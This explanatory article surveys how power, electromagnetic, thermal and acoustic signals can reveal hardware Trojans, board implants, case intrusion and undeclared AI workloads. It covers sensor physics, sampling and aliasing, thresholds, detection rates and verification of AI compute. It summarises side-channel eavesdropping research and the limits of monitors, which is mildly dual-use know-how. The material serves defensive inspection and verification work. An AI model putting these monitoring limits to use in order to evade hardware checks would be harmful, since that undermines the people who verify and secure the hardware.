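# Detecting tampering in computing hardware from power, electromagnetic, thermal and acoustic signals

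## What physical side channels are and what counts as tampering

A physical side channel is an unintended by-product of computation, such as current, radiation, heat or sound, that carries information about what a piece of hardware is or what it is doing. In *Side Channels*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson recalls learning to program in 1972 on an IBM 1401 with a 1.5 MHz clock. A radio tuned to that frequency in the machine room gave a loud whistle that varied with the data, and some people used it to debug their programs.

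Most research since then has dealt with eavesdroppers, who measure such signals to steal encryption keys. Power is the most studied signal, accounting for 36.5% of the work on side-channel attacks published between 2015 and 2020, according to *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra, 2025). But a defender can use the same signals. If a machine has a recognisable pattern of current, radiation, heat and sound, a departure from that pattern may mean that someone has interfered with the machine.

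The interference can be tampering or abnormal operation. Tampering is an unauthorised physical change to hardware, whether inside a chip, on a board or to an enclosure. Abnormal operation means the hardware runs work that differs from what its owner expects or has declared, with or without a physical change. For example, an intruder who uses a stolen password to mine cryptocurrency on an intact server causes abnormal operation without tampering.

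### Why computation leaks

Digital chips hold bits as electric charge. Every wire and transistor input acts as a small capacitor that reads as 1 when charged and 0 when not. Writing a 1 takes energy CV² from the supply, where C is the capacitance and V the supply voltage. Half of that energy is stored in the capacitor, and the other half turns into heat during charging. When the bit returns to 0, the stored half also turns into heat. Charging and discharging also produce electric and magnetic fields, and the chip's metal wiring layers radiate some of the energy like antennas. *From the Two-Capacitor Paradox to Electromagnetic Side-Channel Mitigation in Digital Circuits* (2025) traces this process from the single transistor upwards.

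Added up over a chip, this gives the power law that Sanjaya and colleagues use:

P = aCV²f + P_static

P is the power that the chip draws, in watts. The activity factor a is the share of the capacitance that switches in an average clock cycle, C is now the capacitance of the whole chip, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. P_static is V multiplied by the leakage current, which flows whenever the chip has power, even if nothing switches. The switching term dominated in older chips, but transistors have since become leakier and far more numerous, and in some devices the two terms are now similar in size.

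Running a new program changes a, and so does processing new data. *SPARC* (2026), a method for finding information leaks in processor designs before manufacture, is designed to locate this dependence on data. Extra circuitry increases C and the leakage. V and f can change without tampering, because many processors adjust both to their load, so a monitor has to tolerate those changes.

An invented but plausible chip might have C = 100 nanofarads, V = 0.8 volts, f = 1.5 gigahertz and 10 watts of static power. It would draw 19.6 watts in total when running a light program with a = 0.1, and 48.4 watts when running a heavy one with a = 0.4. Enlarging the circuit by one part in ten thousand would add about 5 milliwatts during the heavy program if the addition switched as much as its surroundings, and about 1 milliwatt if it sat idle. The two programs are easy to tell apart, but finding the extra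 circuit from total power alone is close to hopeless, so inspectors have to measure closer to the silicon, average many measurements or look for some other trace.

A changing current produces a changing magnetic field. *Exploiting Per-Core Leakage* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in a processor. At each rising clock edge the circuits draw a pulse of current, so the chip's power wiring radiates at the clock frequency. Different instructions switch on different blocks of circuitry, which changes the size of the pulses, much as speech varies the strength of an AM radio station's carrier wave. A loop that repeats every T seconds therefore adds peaks to the spectrum at the clock frequency plus and minus 1/T, 2/T and so on. The paper's test loop takes 17 clock cycles, so at a clock of 1.5 GHz its peaks would be about 88 MHz apart. An idle core produces a single clean peak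 or none.

Nearly all the power that a chip draws ends up as heat. Because metal and silicon take time to warm, temperature lags behind power and brief events blur together. Genkin, Shamir and Tromer (2013), in *RSA key extraction via low-bandwidth acoustic cryptanalysis*, attribute the useful part of a computer's sound to capacitors and coils in the voltage regulator, not the fan or the hard disk. These parts vibrate as the regulator adjusts to the processor's changing demand for power. On almost all the machines they tested, mostly laptops, they could tell from the sound whether the processor was idle or busy. A microphone is far too slow to pick up single instructions, but an operation that lasts many milliseconds can leave a recognisable tone.

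### Four things one may want to detect

| What has happened | Signals that could change | With the power off | While the alteration is dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone altered a circuit in manufacture | Current, radiation and heat when the extra circuit switches; leakage; impedance | The circuit is there but emits nothing | Leakage and impedance only |
| Someone added or swapped a part on a board | Impedance of the board's wiring; current, if the part draws any | The impedance change remains | Impedance, perhaps a small standby current |
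| Someone opened the case or inserted a probe | Radio reflections inside the case; light; airflow and temperature | The reflections differ while the lid is off or the probe is in | A probe disturbs the reflections whether or not anyone reads from it |
| An unexpected program is running | Current, radiation, heat, sound | Nothing | Nothing until the program executes |

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit, usually designed to stay dormant until a rare trigger occurs. Until then it adds almost no switching, and a skilled designer can also remove most of its leakage current. Jin and Sullivan, in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, designed a Trojan with power gating, in which a switch cuts the block off from the supply, and showed that it could evade side-channel fingerprinting while dormant. But the block still occupies silicon and connects to its neighbours,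 which alters the chip's impedance (its opposition to alternating current). Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, transmit a signal towards the chip and look for such changes in the reflection, a method they tested on physical devices. The Trojan can be dormant during the test, but the chip must be running, because the chip's ordinary switching modulates the reflected signal.

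Impedance is easier to measure on a circuit board. It is a property of the metal and the components, so an instrument can measure it with the board switched off. *Impedance Leakage Vulnerability and its Utilization in Reverse-engineering Embedded Software* (2023) cites earlier work that detected modified boards by measuring impedance at several places. How easily this method detects an implant depends on how the implant's designer attached it. According to *SenTrojan* (2026), a paper about malicious analogue circuits hidden in sensors, comparison with a trusted reference may reveal components that tap a signal in parallel but may miss an attack that changes only the length of a wire.

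Opening a metal case or pushing a needle into it changes how radio waves reflect inside. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (*Anti-Tamper Radio*, 2021) put antennas inside a server and, over ten days of normal running, reliably detected needles 1 mm thick pushed 40 mm into it. The server can be off for this effect to occur, but the monitor needs power. Staat and colleagues treat even a temporary power loss as a loss of integrity, since an intruder could have altered the monitor in the meantime. If someone opens the case while the monitor is off and closes it exactly as before, there may be no change to measure afterwards.

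An unexpected program is usually the easiest of the four to detect, because it can change the whole chip's power draw by tens of watts. It also leaves the least evidence, because the signal ends when the program does. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre AI chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished AI training, inference (the use of a finished model) and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy.

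### Tamper resistance, evidence and detection

Engineers avoid the word "tamper-proof", or at least treat it as an aspiration, and speak of more modest properties such as tamper resistance and tamper evidence, neither of which involves a sensor. Tamper resistance makes physical access slow and awkward, for example through one-way screws, strong adhesives, welded plastic or epoxy over the circuit. The encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* defines tamper evidence as the property that interference leaves an irreversible physical change for a later audit to find. Seals provide this, as does paint containing tiny bubbles of another colour that burst and mix when a tool disturbs the surface.

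In tamper detection, the device itself senses the attempt, through a switch under the lid, a light sensor in a dark enclosure or a mesh of fine conductors around the protected parts. The device normally then responds, most often by erasing its secret keys. The review *Hardware-Based Methods for Electronic Device Protection against Invasive and Non-Invasive Attacks* (2023) treats the device as vulnerable from the start of an attack, through its detection, until the response. It also describes a protective mesh with no battery, which checks the hardware at startup but offers no protection while the power is off.

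Monitoring a running server's current or radio reflections with a sensor that stays in place is clearly tamper detection. Testing a newly delivered chip is harder to classify. It resembles an inspection for tamper evidence, but nobody applied a seal beforehand, so the evidence has to come from the altered circuit itself.

### Passive and active sensing

Passive sensing records signals that the hardware emits by itself. The radio beside the IBM 1401 was a passive sensor, and so is a current probe on a supply cable. Active sensing sends a known signal into the hardware and measures what comes back, as the backscattering and anti-tamper radio experiments do. The terms have another meaning in the literature on attacks, where an "active" attacker disturbs a chip, for example with a voltage glitch or a laser, to make it misbehave.

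The choice between passive and active sensing depends largely on whether the target emits anything. Anderson describes a carved Great Seal of the United States that Soviet schoolchildren gave to the American ambassador in Moscow in 1946. It hung in his residence until 1952, when it turned out to contain a cavity that worked as a microphone. The cavity worked only while someone outside the building illuminated it with microwaves, so a passive receiver had nothing to pick up the rest of the time. Bug hunters now use an active instrument called a nonlinear junction detector, which broadcasts a weak radio signal and detects the harmonics that transistors and diodes send back. It can find electronics hidden in a wall, but it is not much help if the bug sits in or near legitimate equipment. A server board is full of legitimate transistors that also send back harmonics, so active sensing still needs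 a reference response for comparison.

### Reference, distance and threshold

That comparison works much the same way for every sensor. Someone first makes a reference, either a recording or a model of the untampered or permitted state. The monitor later takes a measurement, computes its distance from the reference, and flags the measurement if the distance exceeds a threshold.

If a measurement is a list of n numbers, say the signal strength at n frequencies, a simple choice is the Euclidean distance:

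d = √[(x₁ − r₁)² + … + (xₙ − rₙ)²]

Here x is the measurement and r is the reference. With r = (10, 4, 1) and x = (10, 7, 5), the distance is 5, so a monitor with a threshold of 3 would flag the measurement. Most real systems use more elaborate scores but still need a threshold. Some, such as Gargiulo and Kulp's, also learn from labelled examples of prohibited work, so their scores show which group a measurement resembles.

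Chip inspectors would like to use a golden chip, one known to be free of alterations, as the reference, but manufacturing introduces small differences between chips of the same design (process variation), and these can be larger than the effect of a Trojan. Staat and colleagues avoid this problem by recording a reference from each server when they set it up, which works only if nobody has tampered with the server by then. Bae and colleagues record theirs on a separate device of the same type running the same software.

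The threshold has to be higher than the ordinary variation caused by temperature, fans and changing load. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, scores recordings of permitted work that were not used to build the reference model, then sets the threshold so that 5% of them would exceed it. On permitted work from another day, the monitor flagged only 0.6% of one workload and 0.1% of idle time. The actual false-alarm rate can therefore differ from the 5% target and has to be measured on fresh data.

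Two rates describe how well the whole arrangement works. In an invented example, an inspector tests 1,020 servers, 20 of which have an added part.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Untampered | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of tampered (or prohibited) cases that the monitor flags, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of untampered (or permitted) measurements that it flags, here 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. Lowering the threshold might catch one more tampered server but add 70 false flags, raising the detection rate to 95% and the false-positive rate to 10%. A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, because a monitor that flagged every measurement would have a detection rate of 100%. Even with a false-positive rate of 3%, 30 of the 48 flags in the table are false, because untampered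 servers are much more common than tampered ones.

The rates also use different units, since chip inspection rates are per chip, while Kimpson's are per five-second window of current. A false-positive rate of 1% may be tolerable in a test run once per chip but far too high for a monitor that makes a new decision every few seconds.

### Who wants to know

Makers of key-storage modules, the hardened boxes and cards that hold encryption keys for banks and cloud companies, have dealt with tampering the longest. The American standard for these modules is FIPS 140-3, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), which has four security levels. atsec (2019), a testing laboratory, summarises the physical requirements as tamper evidence at the second level, with detection and response for covers and doors from the third. *Tamper Protection*, from the manufacturer Thales, describes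 modules that lock after a tamper event until someone with authority clears it. It cites the older FIPS 140-2, whose certificates NIST planned to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026.

FIPS 140-3 and the international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), both separate physical security from "non-invasive security", which concerns side-channel eavesdropping. Manufacturers who follow these standards therefore try to suppress the signals that an outside monitor would use, and they put their own sensors inside the enclosure.

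Buyers worry that hardware was tampered with before delivery. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by Grunewald and Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns of attackers who alter servers, cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. A buyer often gets one chance to inspect and has no clean example to compare with. Data-centre security teams own the machines, so they can record reference signals and leave sensors in place, but they have to monitor very large numbers of chips whose work keeps changing. They also need to protect their recordings, which would be useful to an eavesdropper.

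The newest group would verify agreements on AI development, if governments make any. Here the verifier, who checks the hardware, does not trust the operator, who runs it. Chips report their own power, temperature and activity through software, but the operator controls that software and could forge the readings or replay old ones. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore propose a probe outside the chip that the verifier owns, though they concede that it would require physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. Even with this probe, the operator still decides what the chip is doing while the verifier records the reference.

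## Measuring power and electromagnetic emissions

A sensor on the silicon can follow a chip's activity from one clock cycle to the next, but the chip's designers have to build it in. A meter on a building's power feed is much easier to install, but it measures the combined power of every machine in the building and gives only a few readings a second. The table lists the options, starting with those closest to the chip. Its speeds are for particular instruments, so other models will differ.

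| Sensor | Speed | What it can resolve | Access needed | Who controls the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage sensor on the die | About one clock cycle | Activity in nearby circuits | A place in the chip's design | Whoever designed or programmed the chip |
| On-chip telemetry | About 10 new values a second | Average power of one accelerator card | A software login | The operator |
| Shunt or Hall sensor | 5,000 to 20,000 samples a second | Steady and changing current in one supply line | An open server and a break in the line | The sensor's owner |
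| Clamp-on Rogowski coil | 34 Hz to 30 MHz | Changes in a cable's current | An open server and a reachable cable | The sensor's owner |
| Near-field magnetic probe | Depends on the coil and recorder | One cable, or one area of a chip | A few millimetres' distance, sometimes with the heat sink off | The sensor's owner |
| Antenna | A chosen band, often around the clock frequency | Emissions from all nearby hardware | A metre or so, with little metal in between | The sensor's owner |
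| Rack meter | 1 to 10 readings a second | The sum of all servers in the rack | The rack's power feed | The meter's owner |
| Facility meter | About 10 readings a second in current proposals | The sum of the whole site, often with cooling | The site's power feed | The meter's owner |

Even when someone else owns the meter, the operator often controls the power equipment between it and the chips.

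### Voltage sensors on the die

The wiring that brings power into a chip has resistance R and inductance L, which is a tendency to oppose changes in current. When the circuits draw a current I, the voltage that reaches them drops by

V_drop = IR + L(dI/dt)

*Mercury* (2023), a paper on spying on an AI accelerator, uses a formula for the drop in supply voltage that includes a term for how fast the current changes. A sudden burst of activity therefore causes a brief dip in voltage even if the average current barely changes. According to *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (2020), the dips occur near the circuits that draw the power, so a sensor on the die gives some idea of where the activity is.

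Logic gates slow down when their voltage falls, as *SideLine* (2020) explains, so a digital circuit can measure voltage by timing a signal. A ring oscillator does this with a loop of gates whose output keeps flipping and a counter that counts the cycles. If the loop runs at 200 MHz, counting for 1 microsecond gives about 200 cycles, so the smallest detectable change in frequency is 0.5%. Counting for 100 microseconds improves this to 0.005% but averages over everything that happens in that time. *Programmable RO (PRO)* (2021) attributes the low sampling rate of such sensors to the counter.

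A time-to-digital converter is faster. It sends a clock signal down a chain of buffers and records how many the signal passes within one cycle. The delay of a single buffer limits the converter's precision. If the signal normally passes 100 buffers, a slowdown of much less than 1% may not change the reading. *Securing Cloud FPGAs Against Power Side-Channel Attacks* (2023) notes that temperature and process variation also shift the output, so each sensor needs its own reference.

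Most of this work used FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer can reconfigure. *ChipletQuake* (2025) uses a grid of time-to-digital converters on one die of a multi-die FPGA to check the integrity of the package. The buyer of a finished accelerator cannot add circuits to the chip and would have to trust whatever sensors the manufacturer built in.

### Power readings from the card itself

An accelerator card also measures its own power and reports it through software. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). On the A100 and H100, two data-centre models, the reading updates every 100 milliseconds but averages the power over only 25 of them, so power drawn during the other 75 does not affect it. On one A100, the reported power for the same short program ranged from 80 to 200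 watts.

Under a steady load, the power readings from most of the cards that could be checked against an external meter were accurate to within about 5%. The error was almost exactly proportional to the true power, so the readings are fairly reliable for comparing two tasks on the same card, but not for comparing different cards.

The software also offers a one-second average, which is even slower. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) therefore mainly uses another NVIDIA reading, a running total of energy in millijoules. Subtracting an earlier total from a later one gives the energy used in between.

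The quality of built-in power readings also differs between cards. In *PowerSensor3*, van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues (2025) compared built-in readings with those from an external sensor they designed. The readings from an NVIDIA RTX 4000 Ada missed short dips in power between phases of a computation, while those from an AMD W7700 closely matched the external sensor.

A big advantage of telemetry is that it is already available. External meters can be more accurate, but they need dedicated equipment and are hard to deploy across a large cluster, according to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026). Telemetry is the sensible place to start for an owner who trusts the software on the machines and so need not worry about forged readings.

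### Measuring current in a supply line

A shunt resistor is a very small resistance inserted into the supply line. By Ohm's law, the voltage across it is proportional to the current. Yang and colleagues used an external meter with a 1-milliohm shunt. A current of 12.5 amps, or 150 watts at 12 volts, produces 12.5 millivolts across such a shunt and dissipates only 0.16 watts as heat. The method works for both steady and changing currents, but other parts of the instrument can limit the recording rate. This meter sampled 34,000 times a second internally, but its data link limited the recordings to 5,000 samples a second.

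A Hall sensor responds to the magnetic field around a current, so the circuit that measures current needs no electrical connection to the supply. Van der Vlugt and colleagues used Hall sensors in a device that records current and voltage in up to four supply lines, 20,000 times a second, and has less than €100 of components. They measure voltage as well because power is current times voltage, and the supply voltage drops under load.

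Both of these sensors require a break in the line. A Rogowski coil does not. It is a long, thin coil of wire with no iron core, which bends into a loop around a cable. The current in the cable creates a magnetic field through the turns, and when that field changes it induces a voltage:

V = −M(dI/dt)

M is a constant that depends on the coil's geometry. An integrator circuit adds up the voltage over time to reconstruct the current's shape. If the current is constant, dI/dt is zero and the coil produces no voltage, whether the cable carries 5 amps or 50, so the integrator cannot recover the constant part of the current. It would also accumulate small errors indefinitely, so designers make it filter out very slow changes.

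The probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used responds from 34 Hz to 30 MHz. If its response below 34 Hz falls in proportion to frequency, a current swing that repeats once a second would appear at about 1/34 of its true size. The slow pattern may still show up as a change in the strength of the faster ripple. Kimpson, using the same type of probe, calculates that strength for every 2 milliseconds of recording.

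Even a clamp's reading depends on where it is placed. Gargiulo and Kulp put theirs around all the positive wires of the supply cable. If the clamp also enclosed the return wires, the magnetic fields of the opposite currents would largely cancel.

A plug-in accelerator card draws up to 75 watts through its mainboard slot (10 at 3.3 volts and the rest at 12 volts) and anything beyond that through an auxiliary cable. A probe on the auxiliary cable therefore misses the current that enters through the slot, which Kimpson lists as a limitation. To measure both, van der Vlugt and colleagues modified a riser card, a small board that sits between the slot and the accelerator. They routed its power lines through two sensors and left its data lines unchanged. Yang and colleagues also used a riser, but theirs did not capture the 3.3-volt line, so they could underestimate a card's power by up to 10 watts.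 Accelerators that mount flat on a carrier board, such as NVIDIA's SXM modules, have no auxiliary cable to clamp, so a builder would have to measure the feed to the whole board.

### Magnetic probes and antennas

A measurement on a supply line gives the total current drawn by everything the line feeds. If one part of a chip draws an amp more and another part an amp less, the total does not change. A magnetic probe held over the chip responds much more strongly to the nearest currents, so it can detect this shift.

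The field of a small current loop weakens with the cube of the distance. If a probe is 1 mm above one loop and an identical loop is 5 mm to the side, the second loop is 5.1 mm from the probe and its field there is roughly 130 times weaker, ignoring orientation. An inspector can therefore map the chip by moving the probe in small steps. But raising the probe from 1 mm to 1.2 mm would cut the reading by 42%, so refitting it carelessly can make an unaltered chip look altered. An inspector who leaves a probe in place should fix it rigidly before recording the reference.

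Placing a probe close to a chip is often awkward. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes an attack that requires removing the GPU's heat sink to put a probe near the chip's surface. Removing the heat sink may be acceptable on a test bench, but hardly in a working server.

The power cable is easier to reach. Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a $3 contactless induction sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable and could distinguish the separate steps of a neural network, because the current drops sharply between them. The sensor measures the total current drawn by everything the cable feeds, so it can't localise activity within the chip any better than a clamp can.

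Farther away, the useful signal is a radio wave. In *Kraken* (2026), researchers recorded an NVIDIA 4090 with an antenna 25 cm from the chip, and again from 100 cm with a pane of glass in between. The conventional boundary beyond which a source's field behaves as a radio wave is

R = 2D²/λ

where D is the width of the source and λ the wavelength. With a chip 2.5 cm wide and a wavelength of 12 cm, R is about 1 cm. The paper cautions that something other than the chip may be radiating, in which case the boundary would be somewhere else. In open space beyond the boundary, field strength falls in proportion to distance, so moving from 25 to 100 cm makes the signal four times weaker even without the glass. The survey also reports an attack that picked up GPU signals from up to 6 metres away, even through a wall.

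Most of the fluctuation in a GPU's supply current is below 20 kHz, where the wavelength is 15 km or more and a small antenna receives almost no radiated signal. Antenna measurements therefore have to use much higher frequencies, such as the clock's, and infer the chip's activity from changes in signal strength. An antenna a metre from a rack also receives signals from many chips at once, often with nearly the same clock frequency, so it is hard to isolate one chip's signal.

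Metal between the hardware and the antenna can block the signal completely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) reports that some specialised enclosures achieve about 100 decibels of attenuation between 100 MHz and 10 GHz, which reduces field strength by a factor of 100,000. Low frequencies are harder to block. In solid aluminium, a field falls to about a third of its strength over 2.6 micrometres at 1 GHz, but over 0.6 mm at 20 kHz and 11 mm at 60 Hz. An ordinary server case blocks less than a specialised enclosure because it has vents and seams. An antenna inside the case avoids most of this loss. Readings from an antenna outside the case may change after someone opens a door or moves a cable.

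### Sampling rate and aliasing

A recorder that takes f_s evenly spaced samples a second can represent frequencies only up to f_s/2, the Nyquist frequency. Any faster signal appears in the recording at a false, lower frequency, an effect called aliasing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the example of a cycle that repeats 0.9 times a second, which a meter taking one sample a second would show as a 0.1 Hz wave.

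Yang and colleagues saw the same effect on real cards. Their test program switched between high and low power about every 50 milliseconds, so each full cycle took almost exactly the 100 milliseconds between power readings. On an A100, the reported power drifted up and down although the pattern of work never changed, because each 25-millisecond measurement covered a slightly different part of the cycle. The RTX 3090, a gaming card, averages over the full 100 milliseconds, so its reported power stayed flat.

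An analogue filter in front of the converter prevents aliasing by removing frequencies above f_s/2 before sampling. Software cannot do this afterwards, because the false frequencies already look like real ones. Kimpson recorded 199,808 samples a second without such a filter. At that rate, a voltage regulator switching at 250 kHz would appear at about 50 kHz. During AI training, the aliased signal made up at most 0.32% of the variance in the recording, which hardly matters. On an idle GPU, it could have been up to 13 times the genuine variance, so the idle recordings may mostly reflect frequencies above f_s/2.

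Many meters also average over a window before they report. For a window of τ seconds, a fluctuation of frequency f keeps this share of its size:

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

When a meter averages power over a window of 0.1 seconds, a cycle that repeats once a second keeps 98% of its size in the readings. With a half-second window it keeps 64%, and with a one-second window it vanishes, because each reading covers exactly one full cycle. Someone choosing a meter should therefore ask for the averaging window as well as the number of readings per second.

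### Why fast detail fades away from the chip

The current a chip draws can change within nanoseconds, far faster than a distant power supply can respond. Designers therefore place capacitors on the chip, in its package and around it on the board. These capacitors supply the sudden bursts of current, then recharge more slowly from the power supply. The current in the power cable is therefore smoother, and the bursts are barely visible in it.

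A resistance R feeding a capacitance C passes slow changes and weakens changes at frequencies well above 1/(2πRC). With 10 milliohms and 2 millifarads, this limit is about 8 kHz, and a 1 MHz fluctuation is weakened by a factor of about 126. Real supply networks have many such stages, plus regulators with their own limits.

Recordings from H200 cables contain mostly low-frequency signal. Gargiulo and Kulp made a trial recording at 100 million samples a second and found little above 1 MHz. Kimpson found 99.3% of the variance of a training recording below 20 kHz. A very fast recorder therefore adds little information for a probe on these cables. A builder who needs to see single clock cycles has to place the probe closer to the silicon.

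Power supplies smooth the signal again on the way to the rack. Their large capacitors supply the server between peaks of the mains voltage, so fast changes in its power draw may hardly reach the wall socket. Batteries and filters can remove still more of the signal. How much remains in a real AI data centre is uncertain. Kimpson and colleagues' facility study is a simulation that by default assumes the power delivery path leaves the signal unchanged. They say their claims about what reaches an outside meter remain predictions until someone measures at the chip and outside at the same time.

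Measuring power farther from an accelerator also dilutes its signal, because a server's total power includes processors, memory, fans, storage and conversion losses. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) separates some of these components with readings from the baseboard management controller, a small computer on the mainboard that monitors the server. This computer reports once a second, and the operator normally controls it too.

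*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) compares a workstation's power draw at the wall socket with the power its GPU reported, using 13,571 pairs of readings. At idle, the workstation drew 26 watts more than the GPU reported. The gap grew to 68–80 watts with ordinary workloads and 180–230 watts with programs that also kept the CPU busy. A wall meter can therefore reveal work that GPU telemetry misses, but its baseline depends on what the rest of the machine is doing.

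### Finding a small extra load

Suppose that someone has added a part that draws a steady 0.1 watts. The inspector's meter gives 20 readings a second, each with an independent random error of 4 watts (one standard deviation). These are the settings of Kimpson and colleagues' simulated meter, and they call the 4 watts illustrative. The average of N readings has an error of 4/√N watts. For the extra 0.1 watts to stand out by five standard deviations,

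0.1 = 5 × 4/√N, so √N = 200 and N = 40,000

At 20 readings a second, this takes 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, if the inspector already knows the untampered power exactly. If the inspector has to measure that reference with the same noisy meter, the measurement adds its own error, and each of the two recordings has to last 4,000 seconds.

Averaging reduces random noise on real sensors about as much as theory predicts. When van der Vlugt and colleagues averaged blocks of 20 samples, the noise fell from 0.722 to 0.163 watts, a factor of 4.4, close to the predicted √20, or about 4.5. This suggests that averaging enough samples would reveal a 0.1-watt signal.

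Unfortunately, the power draw of untampered hardware varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an idle A100 in several conditions, using the card's own energy counter. It drew as little as 62.9 watts before any program had started and as much as 96.2 watts just after heavy work. The higher draw then fell to 76.5 watts over five consecutive recordings. *Verified Instruction-Level Energy Consumption Measurement for NVIDIA GPUs* (2020) likewise describes a TITAN V whose power fell in steps after a program finished.

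If the baseline is uncertain by s watts, the error of the average becomes

√(4²/N + s²)

Taking more readings shrinks only the first term. To detect an extra load of 0.1 watts at five standard deviations, the inspector needs a total error of no more than 0.02 watts, so s must be smaller still. The A100's idle power changed by 33 watts, over 300 times the load the inspector is looking for. If the inspector recorded the reference on a cold card and the test on a warm one, the results could differ by tens of watts without any tampering, even with a tiny statistical error. The sensor may not be stable enough either. Under a constant laboratory load, the average readings from van der Vlugt and colleagues' sensor fluctuated by ±0.09 watts over 50 hours, which is excellent for its intended use but almost as large as the extra load.

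It helps to bring the machine to the same temperature and state before each recording. If the extra part switches at a known frequency, the inspector can also search at that frequency, where slow drift has little effect.

Another option is to measure a single supply rail, one of the lines that deliver a fixed voltage to part of the board. For example, if a server idles at 400 watts and drifts by 5%, its total power varies by 20 watts. If one of its 3.3-volt rails carries 2 watts and also drifts by 5%, that rail varies by only 0.1 watts. An added part that draws 1 watt from the rail would be hidden by the drift in the server's total but would stand out on the rail. A part that draws 0.1 watts might still be indistinguishable from drift. The sensor's error is also smaller at a lower voltage, because the same error in current means less power. Van der Vlugt and colleagues give a worst case of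 ±1.2 watts for their 3.3-volt module and ±4.2 watts for the 12-volt version.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest that verifiers could also measure per-rail power, but have not tested this. The method also depends on measuring the right rail, and an inspector who does not know what was added may have to instrument all of them.

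## Measuring heat and sound

Measuring the supply current with a good probe shows most of what temperature and sound reveal about a chip's computation, and shows it sooner and more precisely. But temperature and fan noise also depend on the cooling system, which an intruder can alter without much effect on power.

### How temperature follows power

If a chip draws a steady P watts, it settles at the temperature

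T = T_air + RP

R is the thermal resistance between the chip and the air, in kelvins per watt (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius). With R = 0.1, a 300-watt chip runs 30 degrees hotter than the air around it, and each extra watt adds only 0.1 degrees. Software often reports temperature in whole degrees, and here one degree corresponds to 10 watts.

The chip takes a while to settle, because the heat sink stores heat as it warms. The time constant is

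τ = RC

where C is the heat capacity, the energy that warms the heat sink by one degree. A heat sink with 110 grams of aluminium has a C of about 100 joules per degree, so τ is 10 seconds. After a jump in power, the temperature covers almost two-thirds of the way to its new value in the first 10 seconds, and 95% of it in 30 seconds.

Faster changes mostly average out. A power swing that repeats f times a second has its effect on temperature divided by

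√(1 + (2πfτ)²)

At one swing a second and a time constant of 10 seconds, this is about 63. A 1-watt swing would then move the temperature by 0.0016 degrees, and even a 300-watt swing by only about half a degree.

Real hardware has many time constants. A small patch of silicon warms within milliseconds, a heat sink within seconds and a room within minutes. Engineers therefore divide a chip into a grid of cells, and the temperature of each cell i follows

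C_i (dT_i/dt) = P_i − Σ (T_i − T_j)/R_ij

The sum runs over the neighbouring cells j. A cell warms when its circuits produce more heat than flows out to its neighbours. The equation has the same form as that for a resistor-capacitor network, with temperature in place of voltage and heat flow in place of current.

### Thermal sensors and infrared cameras

A basic on-die thermal sensor is a ring oscillator with a counter, much like the voltage sensors described earlier. The oscillator's speed depends on both temperature and voltage, so noise in the supply voltage can look like a change in temperature. *Temperature Tracking* (Forte, Bao and Srivastava, 2013) mentions an AMD Opteron processor with 38 thermal sensors. Manufacturers include these sensors to prevent overheating, so a monitor that uses them needs little extra hardware, but it may miss a hot spot between two sensors.

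An infrared camera maps the temperature of the whole surface in front of it. On a working accelerator, that surface is the heat sink, which spreads the chip's heat before it reaches the surface. Bare metal also emits little infrared and reflects its surroundings. To map the chip itself, an inspector has to remove the heat sink and cool the chip another way, which is practical only on a test bench. Cameras can stay in place to monitor whole machines. *AC/DCIM* (Wüstrich, Gallenmüller and colleagues, 2022) cites work that used thermal imaging to find anomalies in cloud data centres.

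### Looking for Trojans by temperature

A hardware Trojan may have almost no effect on power while dormant but a large one when it activates. Forte and colleagues give the example of a serial-port controller whose Trojan blocks all transmission. The Trojan changed the circuit's total power by 3% while dormant and reduced it by 40% when activated. They proposed to detect such changes with a chip's existing thermal sensors while the chip is in use. They knew of only one other paper that used temperature to find Trojans. That work, developed in parallel, used an infrared camera to test chips before they went into service.

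Their method tracks the chip's temperature with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines predictions with noisy measurements. At each step, the filter predicts the temperature of all 320 grid cells from its previous estimate and the chip's expected power. It then subtracts the prediction from the sensor readings to get the residual, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the readings. The more precise the sensors are, the further it moves.

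If the residuals come only from sensor noise, their signs are random, so the product of each residual and the next averages near zero. Unexpected heat pushes the residuals in the same direction, so the products are positive. For example, residuals of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 degrees give products of 0.20 and 0.24, while 0.5, −0.4 and −0.6 give −0.20 and 0.24, which nearly cancel. The monitor averages the last 50 products and raises an alarm if the average stays beyond a threshold for more than ten steps.

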